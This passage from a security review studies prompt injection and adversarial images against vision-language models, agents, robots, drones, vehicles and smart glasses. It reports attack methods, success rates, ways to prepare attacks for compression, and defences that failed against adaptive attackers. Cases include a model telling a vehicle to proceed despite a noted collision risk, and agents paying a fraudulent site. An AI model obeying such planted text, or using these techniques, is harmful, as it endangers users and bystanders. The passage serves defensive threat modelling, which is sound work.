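| Biased description of a person | 25% | 3% |
| Negative account of an event | 12% | 2% |
| Offensive language | 7% | 0% |

Most of the underlying figures are consistent with 26 photographs per scenario, so a true rate of about 89% could still produce a 100% result. The averages also combine very different results from different models. Gemini 3 Flash never called the stairs safe, but it gave the biased description in 92% of cases.

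A second defence weakened the parts of the model's internal image representation that changed most when the text was present. The researchers tested it on two models in the navigation scenario, and the success rates were the same as with the filter. Since this defence also needs the filter's cleaned picture for comparison, the test gives no reason to prefer it.

### Signs shown to drones and vehicles

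In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs intended to change what a machine does. They used three digital tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, finding a police car from a drone, and choosing a car's next action in real street photographs. They then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle, whose model should have told it to stop for an obstacle. The attacker could query the model beforehand but not inspect its parameters.

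The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's intended answer, first without a sign and then with one. The digital results are for pictures that the researchers had not used to prepare the attack.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, digital sign | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone search, digital sign | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving, digital sign | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
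| Robotic vehicle, printed sign, first position | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, printed sign, second position | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases even without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

The printed signs did about as well as the digital ones in the driving task. This is only loose evidence that printing does little to weaken the attack, because the scenes were different and the paper reports no digital result for the robotic vehicle's own scene. For the baseline, the researchers removed both the signs and the objects that carried them, but a blank sign would have been a better control.

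Some signs failed even though the model could presumably read them, and one of these succeeded after a change of colour alone. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with suitable wording succeeded in 25.5% of cases in plain colours and 72.8% after the researchers also adjusted their appearance. Preparing a sign for a single view raised its success in that view to 84%, but it worked in only 48% of new views. The success of printed text can therefore also depend on the scene, although far less than that of the screenshot patches that failed completely on a new screen.

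Burbano and colleagues also tried a perturbed patch in the landing task, with white-box access to LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. The patches were digital, so ink and lighting can't explain why they did worse than words. Words seem to do better partly because of how these models reason about a scene, though the two attacks were tested on different models.

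### A wrong description and a wrong action

A model can describe a scene correctly and still choose the wrong action. In one of the robotic vehicle tests, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the vehicle to proceed because of the sign. Better object recognition would not have prevented that error.

Other attacks change only the model's description of a scene. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) put objects carrying text in virtual and real scenes and asked models what the scenes showed. They counted an attempt as successful only if the text misled the model about the scene, not if the model merely reported the words. On two models, the success rates were 63% and 65% in virtual scenes and 52% and 56% in real ones. The 216 pictures of real scenes included copies altered by software. If every photograph was copied once for each of the five kinds of alteration,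 only 36 were originals.

A false description can lead to a wrong action if a robot stores it. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that keeps a map of the objects it has seen. A misleading label could put a false entry in the map, and the robot still relied on that entry once the label was out of view. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%), and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object.

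The robot's original recognition software was not vulnerable to printed words, so the researchers added CLIP to make the robot vulnerable. They also drew the 59 episodes from a set of 1,199, because the robot completed few of its tasks even without an attack. The result shows how an error can spread through this kind of robot, but not how common such errors would be in homes.

Burbano and colleagues also followed a simulated drone through its landing. Without a sign, it always landed on the safer roof, and with one, it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. For the real robotic vehicle, they calculated the rates from the commands the model gave in response to photographs. None of these studies reports how often a real machine carried out a dangerous action. With smart glasses, the wearer decides whether to act on the advice and may notice that it is wrong, but someone who relies on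 the glasses because they can't see the stairs is less likely to notice.

### When the user has asked for something else

A robot usually has an instruction from its operator, and the printed text has to compete with that instruction. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note on the table. They asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, but did not move the arm.

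The researchers also checked whether each model's explanation mentioned the note. This splits the success rate into two factors:

attack success ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys it, given that it mentions it)

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

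Distance and blur mainly affect whether a model can read the note. Training a model to distrust instructions in its surroundings affects whether it follows the note once it has read it. These two factors can be separated only approximately, since a model may read a note without mentioning it.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels failed in all 1,350 attempts against a competing command. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule also failed every time when the operator had only named the right basket. But when the operator's command stated a sorting rule, these notes succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, so more detailed instructions are not always safer. The researchers think an explicit rule gives the note something to replace.

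The full study ran 5,670 trials on only 63 different photographs. The researchers repeated each combination of picture and command ten times at a temperature of 0, where a model's answers hardly vary. The trials are good evidence about these notes on this table, but they don't measure the effects of distance or angle, because the camera and the note stayed in the same place.

### How much concealment the attacker gives up

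Text that a camera can read from several metres away is usually large enough for a passer-by to read too. The kind of faint text that worked in screenshots would probably work poorly on paper, because shadows and sensor noise can easily exceed the difference of a few brightness levels between the text and its background.

Subtler wording can make a sign less suspicious, but the attack then succeeds less often. In a test by Li and Chen, the most explicit text succeeded in 66.9% of cases and the subtlest in 44.6%. An automated score for how realistic the object looked in its surroundings rose only from 61.5 to 67.8 out of 100. In a separate study, 12 people rated the realism of objects placed by the researchers' main method at an average of 4.6 out of 7. Neither measure shows whether someone who read the words would recognise an attack.

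Printing the words in a foreign language hides their meaning from people who can't read it. Ling and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only slightly, from 95% in English to 87% or 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%. Li and colleagues also tried Chinese, German and ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They report that models could still read these versions, but give no separate success rates.

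A printed sign's visibility can protect people if someone nearby can see and question it. A sighted person wearing smart glasses sees the same sign as the camera, but a drone over a roof or a robot in an empty warehouse may have nobody nearby. Even a person who reads the sign may not know that a machine will treat it as an order.

### What defences do to legitimate signs

Removing all text from the picture was the most effective defence in these tests, reducing attack success to zero on all three models in the sorting task. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced success to 0.3% on Gemini and 6.7% on GPT-4o. Asking the model to check its plan against the original command reduced it to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o.

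None of these defences impaired normal sorting, but the robots were sorting fruit, which doesn't require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences could cause problems with warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels. Ling and colleagues likewise found that masking all text gave the strongest protection, while masking only suspicious words preserved more useful signs but let more attacks through. They did not measure how many legitimate signs either version removed.

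Li and colleagues say that their filter has a limited effect on normal use, but they give no figures. The filter looks for instructions, and many legitimate signs are instructions, so it could blur a warning not to enter. Burbano and colleagues make a related objection to text filters for vehicles, because a vehicle sometimes has to obey a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered.

Li and Chen measured false alarms for one detector, which prompted the model to report any instructions in the picture. It flagged 13.9% of clean pictures and missed every attack. With their other four defences, attack success rates were between 39% and 51%.

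Two methods change CLIP itself so that printed words influence it less. *Dyslexify* (2025) improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 31% and largely preserved ordinary object recognition. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports an accuracy loss of less than 1%. These figures measure how well the model recognises objects, not how well it reads signs, the ability such methods are most likely to damage. A robot could score well on object recognition and still be unable to read "Danger" on a door.

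## Does fragility lower the risk, or only lead to sturdier attacks?

The table compares the main cases. In the last column, the first figure is the success rate before the channel or under its easiest conditions, and the second is the rate after the channel or under harder conditions.

| Case | Payload | Channel | Real or simulated | Model access | Success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
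| Liu and colleagues, ordinary iterative attack | Perturbation | Facebook upload | Real | White-box | 98% → 45% |
| The same attack, prepared for Facebook | Perturbation | Facebook upload | Real | White-box | 99% → 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perturbation | Post on X | Real | Transfer to a closed model | No rate for X |
| Nasery and colleagues | Perturbation | Screenshot, compression, cropping | Simulated | Closed models | 100% → 73–100% |
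| Trail of Bits | Text revealed by resizing | The service's own downscaling | Real | Closed products | Worked, no rates |
| Chaikin and Sahib | Faint text | Web page and screenshot | Real | Closed product | Worked, no rates |
| Aichberger and colleagues, patch for one screen | Perturbation | New screen layout | Simulated | White-box | 100% → 0% |
| Han and colleagues | Perturbation | Shop page, then JPEG | Mostly live pages, simulated JPEG | White-box | 91.9% → 75.2% |
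| Seip and Hein | Perturbation | JPEG at quality 90 | Simulated | White-box | 75–98% → 25–32% |
| Wang and colleagues | Printed pattern | Camera of a moving car | Real | Transfer to closed systems | 51.6% in earlier papers → 6.67% |
| Ling and colleagues | Printed words | Vehicle camera, 1 m and 5 m | Real | Black-box | 93.2% → 23.0% |

Preparation explains some of the biggest differences in attack success. It roughly doubled success after a Facebook upload, and Aichberger's patches went from 0% to 100% success on new screens once the researchers had prepared them for many layouts. A large drop in an ordinary attack's success is therefore a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do.

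The best measurements also come mostly from attackers who could inspect the model. No perturbation case in the table combines a real online platform, a closed model and success rates from before and after the upload. Among offline cases, the tests on commercial cars come closest, but their "before" figure comes from other researchers' tests on other models.

### How fragility protects

An attack that ignores the delivery channel can lose most of its effect. The success rate of the method that changed pictures least fell from 100% to 12% on Facebook, and mild JPEG compression removed most of the effect in Seip and Hein's shopping test. Many real attackers are careless, so this fragility offers some protection.

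Fragility is unreliable protection, though, because some old attack methods happen to be sturdy. Liu and colleagues tested a second iterative attack that was not adapted to Facebook, and it still fooled VGG-19 in 77.5% of cases after the upload.

Preparing for the wrong platform helps much less than preparing for the right one. One version of the first iterative attack, prepared with JPEG compression in mind, reached 89.5% on Facebook but only 20.4% on WeChat and 24.5% on QQ. Ordinary images had reached 19.5% on WeChat and 21% on QQ.

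Keeping the processing secret also helps, but only to a degree, because attackers can imitate it. Liu and colleagues built several imitations of Facebook's processing and used them to prepare images against ResNet-50. The crudest imitation raised the success rate after upload from 43.5% to 56%, and the best raised it to 88.5%. Building a good imitation took a few thousand pairs of uploaded and downloaded pictures. Upload limits would make these pairs harder to collect, but not prohibitively so.

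Several processing steps in a row should protect better than one. If an attack survives each of four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it survives all four with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

But the steps may not be independent. If 80% of images can survive every step and the rest fail at the first, overall survival stays at 80% no matter how many steps follow. Real channels probably fall between this case and full independence, because an image that survives heavy compression will usually survive light compression too. Recompressing the prepared Facebook images cut their success rate from 88.5% to 39.5%, which is the best evidence that extra steps lower the risk, but the attacker had not planned for a second round of compression.

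### Testing in private and trying again

An attacker who can test images in private can keep trying until one works. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds even against a defence that stops 95% of attempts. If each variant succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n variants succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each variant independently has a 5% chance of success, 45 variants give a 90% chance of at least one success. An average success rate of 5% therefore gives little protection if the attacker can test variants easily and needs only one image that works.

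Retries also help an attack when many people ask a model about the same picture. Claude Opus 4.6 called the perturbed historical photographs fake in only 37.5% of its answers. Yet for seven of the eight photographs, every model tested, including Claude, gave the false answer at least once in five attempts. If hundreds of people ask about such a picture, some will probably get the false answer, and they can share it.

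But more attempts don't help if p is zero, and targeted success in the identity test was close to zero on all four models at a budget of 4/255. Variants made in the same way may also all fail for the same reason, so 45 of them can raise the chance of success far less than 45 independent attempts would.

Private tests also help an attacker only if the tested channel resembles the victim's. An attacker can learn how X processes an image by posting one, since X presumably processes the next post similarly. Secret processing that stays the same therefore protects only until somebody tests it. A stranger's desktop icons, the products beside a listing and the sunlight on a road sign are harder to test because they change from one victim to the next, so the attacker has to make an image that works across all those conditions.

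Sturdier adversarial images exist, as the 3D-printed turtle and the shopping attack showed. They are usually somewhat easier to notice, because the perturbation has to be larger.

### Defences that fell to prepared attackers

Researchers have already had this argument about deliberate defences. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence whose workings the attacker knows, much as a channel-aware attack is designed for a known channel.

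In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Their developers had claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with white-box access. These attackers usually use the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a change in each pixel. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, which defeated the usual attacks without making the model much harder to fool. The researchers got around six of the seven completely and one partially.

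One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke used ordinary image processing. Its designers had tested five methods: JPEG compression, cropping with rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and two more elaborate ways of rebuilding a picture. The strongest had kept the classifier's accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues got around all five, and their adaptive attack on the strongest produced the chosen wrong label every time.

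The pictures had changed very little. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the paper gives the typical change as 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in its table. Only 0.005 fits the relative change of about 1% that the text also reports, and it corresponds to roughly 1.3 brightness levels out of 255.

Another of the defences, which resized and padded each picture at random, did no better. Its designers' best attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. The adaptive attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero with a budget of about 8/255, even though the researchers counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random versions of a picture. Liu and colleagues measured the drop to 41.5% with random resizing and padding against an unprepared attacker, so it is weak evidence of lasting protection.

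The two defences that held up both trained the model on adversarial images instead of cleaning up the picture. They gave only partial protection. On small pictures, one model was 47% accurate under attack and the other 15%.

Two years later, designers had become much better at testing their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The researchers got around all thirteen using existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

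Tramèr and colleagues think some versions of the underlying ideas might still improve a model's robustness. They also found that no single attack would have beaten every defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs careful individual work. In 2020, attackers therefore needed considerable expert time. They probably need less now, and Google reports that attackers have begun to automate their operations with AI agents.

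### What this record means for ordinary processing

In one respect, a social network's compression should be easier to beat than these defences, because its engineers chose the settings based on file size and appearance, and nobody adjusts them when an attack gets through. The Facebook result confirms that preparation can work on a real platform, at least for an attacker who can inspect the model.

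Preparing for JPEG compression raised Seip and Hein's success rate at quality 75 only from 22.6% to 41.3%, but this was one attempt in one experiment, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what preparation can achieve. Similarly, most of the thirteen defences had withstood an adaptive attack by their own designers before somebody else found a stronger attack.

However, every defence in both studies was claimed to withstand an attacker who could inspect the model and knew how the defence worked, and the researchers tested it against such an attacker. Someone attacking a commercial assistant usually has neither advantage. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one of the broken defences, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other pictures, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

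The record is therefore a good reason not to rely on compression against an attacker who can inspect the model and test the channel. It does not show that a prepared image will survive when the attacker is unfamiliar with both. That attacker has to depend on transfer, and in Han's shopping test, switching to an unrelated model reduced the attack's success far more than JPEG compression did.

### Hidden text is already in use

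Plenty of evidence shows that people hide instructions for AI models outside laboratories, but the instructions in published reports are nearly always ordinary text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from one public archive, and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems. These instructions appeared on roughly eight of every million pages in the archive.

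Many of these instructions are not attacks on users. Site operators placed 80.6% of those in the archive on their own pages, and the most common template across the whole collection instructs the model to return random numbers. Others are meant to keep AI crawlers away or to promote a business. About 70% sat in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display.

These attacks rarely work. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the models had access to the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

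Google searched several versions of the same archive and also found mostly pranks, experiments and self-promotion, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint likewise found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools.

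Reports from the second half of 2026 describe more deliberate fraud. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers a website that posed as software documentation and contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with play money and no spending limit, and the agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested.

Zscaler calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong a claim for a sandbox test. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. Victims could have paid by card, which the site also accepted, but neither Zscaler nor SC Media confirms that anyone did.

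*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes a campaign found by the security company Barracuda. The emails carried a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda doesn't say how far the campaign spread. It lists four common ways of hiding such instructions, all of which use text or code.

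Other cases are cruder. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports on someone who hid an instruction in a court document so an AI model would take their side. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) says that criminals are developing tools for hidden instructions.

Images do appear in the news coverage, but as demonstrations. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) covers security research in which an image could make coding assistants expose sensitive data.

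### What the silence about perturbed images can show

None of these reports describes a perturbed image used against a real victim. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues also wrote about what might be needed "if" attacks like theirs start to appear outside research. A wave of such attacks on a large platform would have attracted attention, so they are probably not both common and conspicuous.

We can't conclude much more than that from the lack of reports, because Google and Khodayari and colleagues searched text for suspicious phrases, which can't find words inside a picture, let alone a perturbation. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, where many perturbed images would presumably appear. Google says that people have seen prompt injections on social media and that it plans to study them separately.

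A successful perturbation is also hard to recognise afterwards. If an assistant recommends the wrong watch or misidentifies a mushroom, the user sees an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the picture the model received and a reason to suspect it, but might have only a recompressed copy.

Suppose that only one attack in 100 ever becomes public. After 100 attacks, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has reported any:

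0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

It would take about 300 attacks to bring that chance below 5%, but only five if half of all attacks became public. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, so the lack of reports puts only a loose limit on how many attacks there have been.

If perturbed images are rare in use, the reason may be that attackers have easier options, rather than that perturbations are fragile. A line of hidden text on a web page takes almost no money or effort to add, needs no preparation for a particular model and reaches many agents unchanged. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tricks, such as physical stickers, often achieve the same ends as perturbations.

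Low success rates don't stop attackers when attempts are that cheap. If 100,000 agents visit a page like the one Zscaler found and one in 1,000 pays $3, the attacker earns $300. A channel that halved the success rate would cut that to $150, which may still exceed the cost of the page. The same loss could make a perturbed image unprofitable, because somebody has to prepare it, test it and perhaps replace it when the model changes.

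This balance could shift if defenders block the easier routes. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements from emails before an assistant reads them, but that would not remove words inside pictures.

Image moderation is an example of how that might happen. In late 2025, people used plain requests to make Grok produce millions of sexual deepfakes, so they didn't need perturbations. X then tightened its rules for edits to pictures of women. When Zhang and colleagues sent xAI's image model such requests with AI-generated pictures, it refused all of them, but it accepted 81% once they perturbed the pictures. The stricter rules created a reason to try this method, though the result doesn't show that anyone is misusing it.

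Attackers who post on X or sell through a large online shop can't use the easier method of adding hidden code to the page, and other people will see any text they write. A perturbed image lets them influence the model without an obvious sign to those readers, so the first real cases could plausibly appear on these sites.

### A judgement for each payload

Fragility does lower the risk from ordinary perturbations. Many fail after routine processing, and an attacker who used the wrong method or prepared for the wrong platform may never learn why. Fragility protects less at larger perturbation budgets, where even images that weren't designed to withstand processing often survive.

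Compression on a familiar platform should offer little protection if the attacker can prepare the perturbation for it and inspect the model or a closely related one. Against closed models, the risk depends on the attacker's goal. Perturbations that cause misrecognition transfer well enough that repeated attempts are a serious concern. Perturbations meant to make a commercial agent write an exact command have not been shown to work even when the file is unaltered, so for now the attacker's inability to inspect the model protects the agent more than the channel does.

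Text that appears when a service shrinks an image is fragile, because the wrong resizing method can ruin it. This fragility hardly helps the defender, since an attacker can test the product and find the right method. However, the operator can prevent this particular attack by changing how the service handles images.

Of the hidden payloads covered here, faint text is the one that delivery channels do the least to stop. Heavy shrinking or compression will eventually make it unreadable, but it stayed readable after a screenshot, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters. Whether the attack causes harm depends mainly on whether the model obeys the text and what the agent can do without approval.

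Printed patterns face the strongest natural obstacles, because the attacker cannot control the constant changes in distance, angle and light. Those obstacles, together with software unfamiliar to the attacker, stopped 28 of 30 attempts to hide signs from commercial cars. That is substantial protection against the published attacks, but the tests did not include an attacker who had bought the same car and practised on it.

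Printed words become much less effective as an attack beyond a few metres. Within that range, viewing them through a camera does little to stop the attack, and the attacker's main difficulty is that people can read the words too.

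## How a threat model should weigh each channel

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could do and how much harm would follow. The delivery channel is one part of it, and the protection a channel gives depends on the rest of the system.

### Questions to ask about the system

A defender can take the questions in this order, because an early answer sometimes settles the later ones.

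1. Who can place an image before the model? On a social network, anyone with an account can. The answer should include indirect routes, such as a picture in a code repository that an agent opens on its own.
2. What processing does the image meet? Each route needs its own answer, and the one with the least processing matters most. An agent that usually works from screenshots may also be able to download the original file.
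3. What can the attacker know or rehearse? Anyone who can use the product can usually test pictures on it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that such rehearsals may be hard to detect because they need few queries.
4. Is the model public? If it is, every attacker has white-box access. There are also cases in between, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, call gray-box. An attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters, for example.
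5. What does a person see? Someone may look at the picture before the model acts on it, but a preview helps only if it shows the version that the model receives.
6. What is the model allowed to do? A false description and an unauthorised payment can start from the same picture.

A threat model should assess what an attacker knows separately from what the attacker controls. If a shopping agent uses open software, a dishonest seller may know everything about it but control only one picture on the page, like the attacker in the test by Han and colleagues.

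### From the picture to the harm

The chance of harm by a given route is a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(survive | reach) × P(affect | reach, survive) × P(harm | reach, survive, affect)

Here "reach" means the image gets to the model, "survive" means the payload is still intact, and "affect" means the payload changes this model's output. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that passed the earlier stages.

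Han's test gives a good estimate of the last factor for the SeeAct agent. The agent's rate of wrong clicks was 90.0%, and its rate of completed wrong choices was 86.9%. Both figures come from the same runs, so we can divide the second by the first, which gives about 97%. This means almost nothing stopped the agent after a wrong click. We can't estimate the first factor from this test, because the researchers put the picture on the page themselves.

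Whether a perturbation survives a channel is hard to separate from whether it affects the model, because the model's response is usually the only evidence that it survived. Most channel tests measure the two together. When the attack uses text in the image, a tester can check survival separately by seeing whether the words are still legible.

### Why rates from different experiments don't multiply

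Multiplying a survival rate from one paper by a transfer rate from another can give a result that is far too high or far too low.

Suppose that half of a set of images are sturdy and survive compression 90% of the time, while the fragile half survive 10% of the time. A compression test would report 50%. A separate test, on uncompressed files, finds that 22% work on an unfamiliar model. Multiplying gives 11%. But if the sturdy images transfer 40% of the time and the fragile ones 4%, the true rate is

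(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.04) / 2 ≈ 18%

If the fragile images are the ones that transfer well, the true rate is only about 4%. Each test would give the same average either way.

Multiplying the probabilities of survival and transfer seems more likely to understate the risk when perturbation budgets vary, because a larger budget tends to help with both. Differences in budget also make studies hard to combine. On the same retail tasks, Han's attack succeeded in 73.2% of cases at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255.

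Studies also use different definitions of success, and some include only preselected images or tasks. A test on a commercial service already includes the effect of that service's resizing, so multiplying its result by a separate figure for resizing would count the same loss twice.

The formula still gives an upper limit, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. If users reject 90% of wrong purchases at a confirmation prompt, the chance of harm by that route is at most 10%, whatever happens to the image during delivery. But that 90% has to be measured on purchases caused by an attack, because people may be much better at rejecting obviously wrong orders.

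### Five tries at 25% each

If an attack works 25% of the time, five independent tries give the attacker a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

In practice, attempts are often not independent, because a target that resisted the first image may resist the next four for the same reason. The table shows three situations with the same average success rate, assuming five attempts against one randomly chosen target.

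| How the 25% arises | One try | At least one success in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 25% chance | 25% | 76% |
| Half the targets are vulnerable, with a 50% chance per try | 25% | 48% |
| A quarter of the targets always fail, and the rest never do | 25% | 25% |

The commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested were close to the bottom row. If the three tries had been independent, each with the overall success rate of 6.67%, about 19% of the combinations of sign, attack and car should have worked at least once, but only 6.67% did.

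Correlation lowers the risk when the attacker needs just one success against a particular target, such as one false answer to screenshot and share. The average number of successes in five tries is still 1.25 in every row of the table, so if each success costs the same amount of money, correlation doesn't change the expected loss but concentrates it on fewer victims.

An attacker can also move on to other targets, which makes the attempts somewhat more independent if those targets run different models. If they run the same model, an image that works once may work on all of them. MITRE describes an attacker who verifies an attack once and then uses it on many devices that run copies of the same model.

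Upload limits slow this process but rarely stop it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that use only a classifier's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With a limit of 50 images a day per account, 1,000 queries would take one account 20 days, or 20 accounts one day.

### Three systems compared

| Question | Chatbot answering about posts | Shopping agent that can pay | Smart glasses that describe scenes |
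|---|---|---|---|
| Who can place an image? | Anyone with an account | Any seller on the site | Anyone who can put up a sign |
| What processing does it meet? | The platform's, then the model's | The shop's, then page rendering and a screenshot | Distance, angle, light and blur, then the device's compression |
| Can the attacker rehearse? | Yes, with private posts | Often, by running the same agent on a listing | Partly, since the wearer chooses where to look from |
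| Is the model public? | Usually not | Sometimes | Usually not |
| What does a person see? | Readers see the post | The user may never see the page | A sighted wearer sees the scene |
| What may the model do? | Publish an answer | Spend money | Describe |

For the chatbot, a perturbed picture in an ordinary post should rank first. Grok misread such pictures on X, so the attack has worked all the way from post to public answer, although nobody has published a success rate.

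Faint text in a post ranks second. It doesn't depend on transfer, but the published demonstrations used web pages and code repositories instead of social networks, and an injected instruction can do less when the chatbot can only answer. Copies of the post, such as screenshots and preview crops, rank third. They did well in *MIRAGE*'s simulated tests, but an attacker seldom needs them while the original post is still online. Text that appears when an image is shrunk ranks last, because the platform's own resizing would probably spoil it before the chatbot's preprocessing could reveal it.

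The ranking for the shopping agent depends on whether the model is open. If it is, a perturbed listing picture comes first, because the attack by Han and colleagues usually succeeded even after simulated JPEG compression. The defender shouldn't count on unpredictable requests to stop the attack either, because average success fell only from 94.1% to 89.8% when Han and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 30 ways.

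If the model is closed and unrelated to any open one, faint text in a listing picture should probably rank first. Comet followed similar text in a screenshot, whereas perturbed product pictures had almost no effect on the two small commercial models that Seip and Hein tested. This ranking is less certain because no published test has combined faint text, a shop's upload system and an agent that can pay. Zscaler's sandbox agent did pay when it ran on a few of the models, but it had read ordinary page text.

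Text revealed at thumbnail size ranks lower for both kinds of model, because it barely raised the rate of harmful actions when Zhao and colleagues tested it on web pages. Photographs of printed material matter only if the agent accepts pictures from the user's camera.

For smart glasses, printed words within about two metres rank first. They succeeded in a sizeable minority of cases in photographs taken with real glasses. The attack by Ling and colleagues needed only a place where the camera would see the text, with no access to the model's inputs or internal workings.

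A perturbed picture on a phone or monitor ranks second, on weaker evidence. Most of *MIRAGE*'s pictures still made image editors refuse a request after a simulation of being photographed on a screen, and a similar refusal can cause trouble when glasses are asked to describe something. Printed perturbations rank lower because they mostly failed against commercial cars, and the physical tests on vision-language models used fixed cameras and small models. Faint print ranks last because shadows and sensor noise would usually hide it.

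Glasses that only describe scenes can still cause harm, especially to a blind wearer who can't check the description. If an update lets the glasses send messages or make payments, the same printed sign could trigger those actions, so the defender should go through the questions again.

### What to count as protection

Incidental recompression deserves the least credit as a defense. A defender may count it when estimating everyday abuse, but the platform can change its settings without warning, and an image that arrives by another route may skip the compression. If an attacker can prepare for the platform, it is safest to assume that recompression gives no protection until a test shows otherwise.

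Deliberate sanitisation, meaning processing that the defender applies to every image to remove payloads, has the advantage that the defender can put it immediately before the model, where every image must pass through it, and can measure its effect. It reduces normal accuracy somewhat, as the shopping tests showed, and only results against an attacker who knows about it should count in its favour.

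Vassilev and colleagues list defences that have lasted better than most. Adversarial training teaches the model with altered images and their correct labels. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to an input and returns the most likely answer. It can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain total size will change the answer, but typically only for some images. Mathematical verification of a network can also give guarantees, but it doesn't scale well. These methods come from work on classifiers, and a bound on small pixel changes doesn't apply to a printed sign.

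Limits on actions deserve the most credit where the model can act, because they apply to every payload, including ones not yet invented. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the software security non-profit OWASP advises developers to assume that a model will eventually follow somebody else's instructions, and to restrict what it may do and where its output may go. A shopping agent with a limit of $200 a month can't lose more than that even if every attack succeeds, so the defender can cap the loss without estimating any probabilities.

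However, a limit has to address the right problem. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. The survey does not cover perturbations against vision models, but Han's results fit the argument. Neither the scanner for malicious page text nor the guard against risky actions did much to stop the attack. A third defence, which compared separate image captions with the agent's own reading, reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

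Action limits also do little for the chatbot and the glasses, whose only output is a description. Limits on what these systems assert are more useful. The chatbot could decline to confirm from a single photograph that a mushroom is edible. The glasses could report that a sign labels the stairs as safe, rather than assert that the stairs are safe, and leave the wearer to judge the sign.

### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks

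A defender who relies on the standard catalogues could easily miss perturbations. The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, lists attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from attacks on generative AI. Evasion, which appears only in the predictive list, covers perturbed images and physical attacks such as printed glasses frames that fool face recognition and stickers on road signs. The generative list includes prompt injection through outside content. A perturbation that makes a vision-language model misidentify a mushroom doesn't fit neatly into either list, although the taxonomy calls the resilience of models that combine images and text an open challenge.

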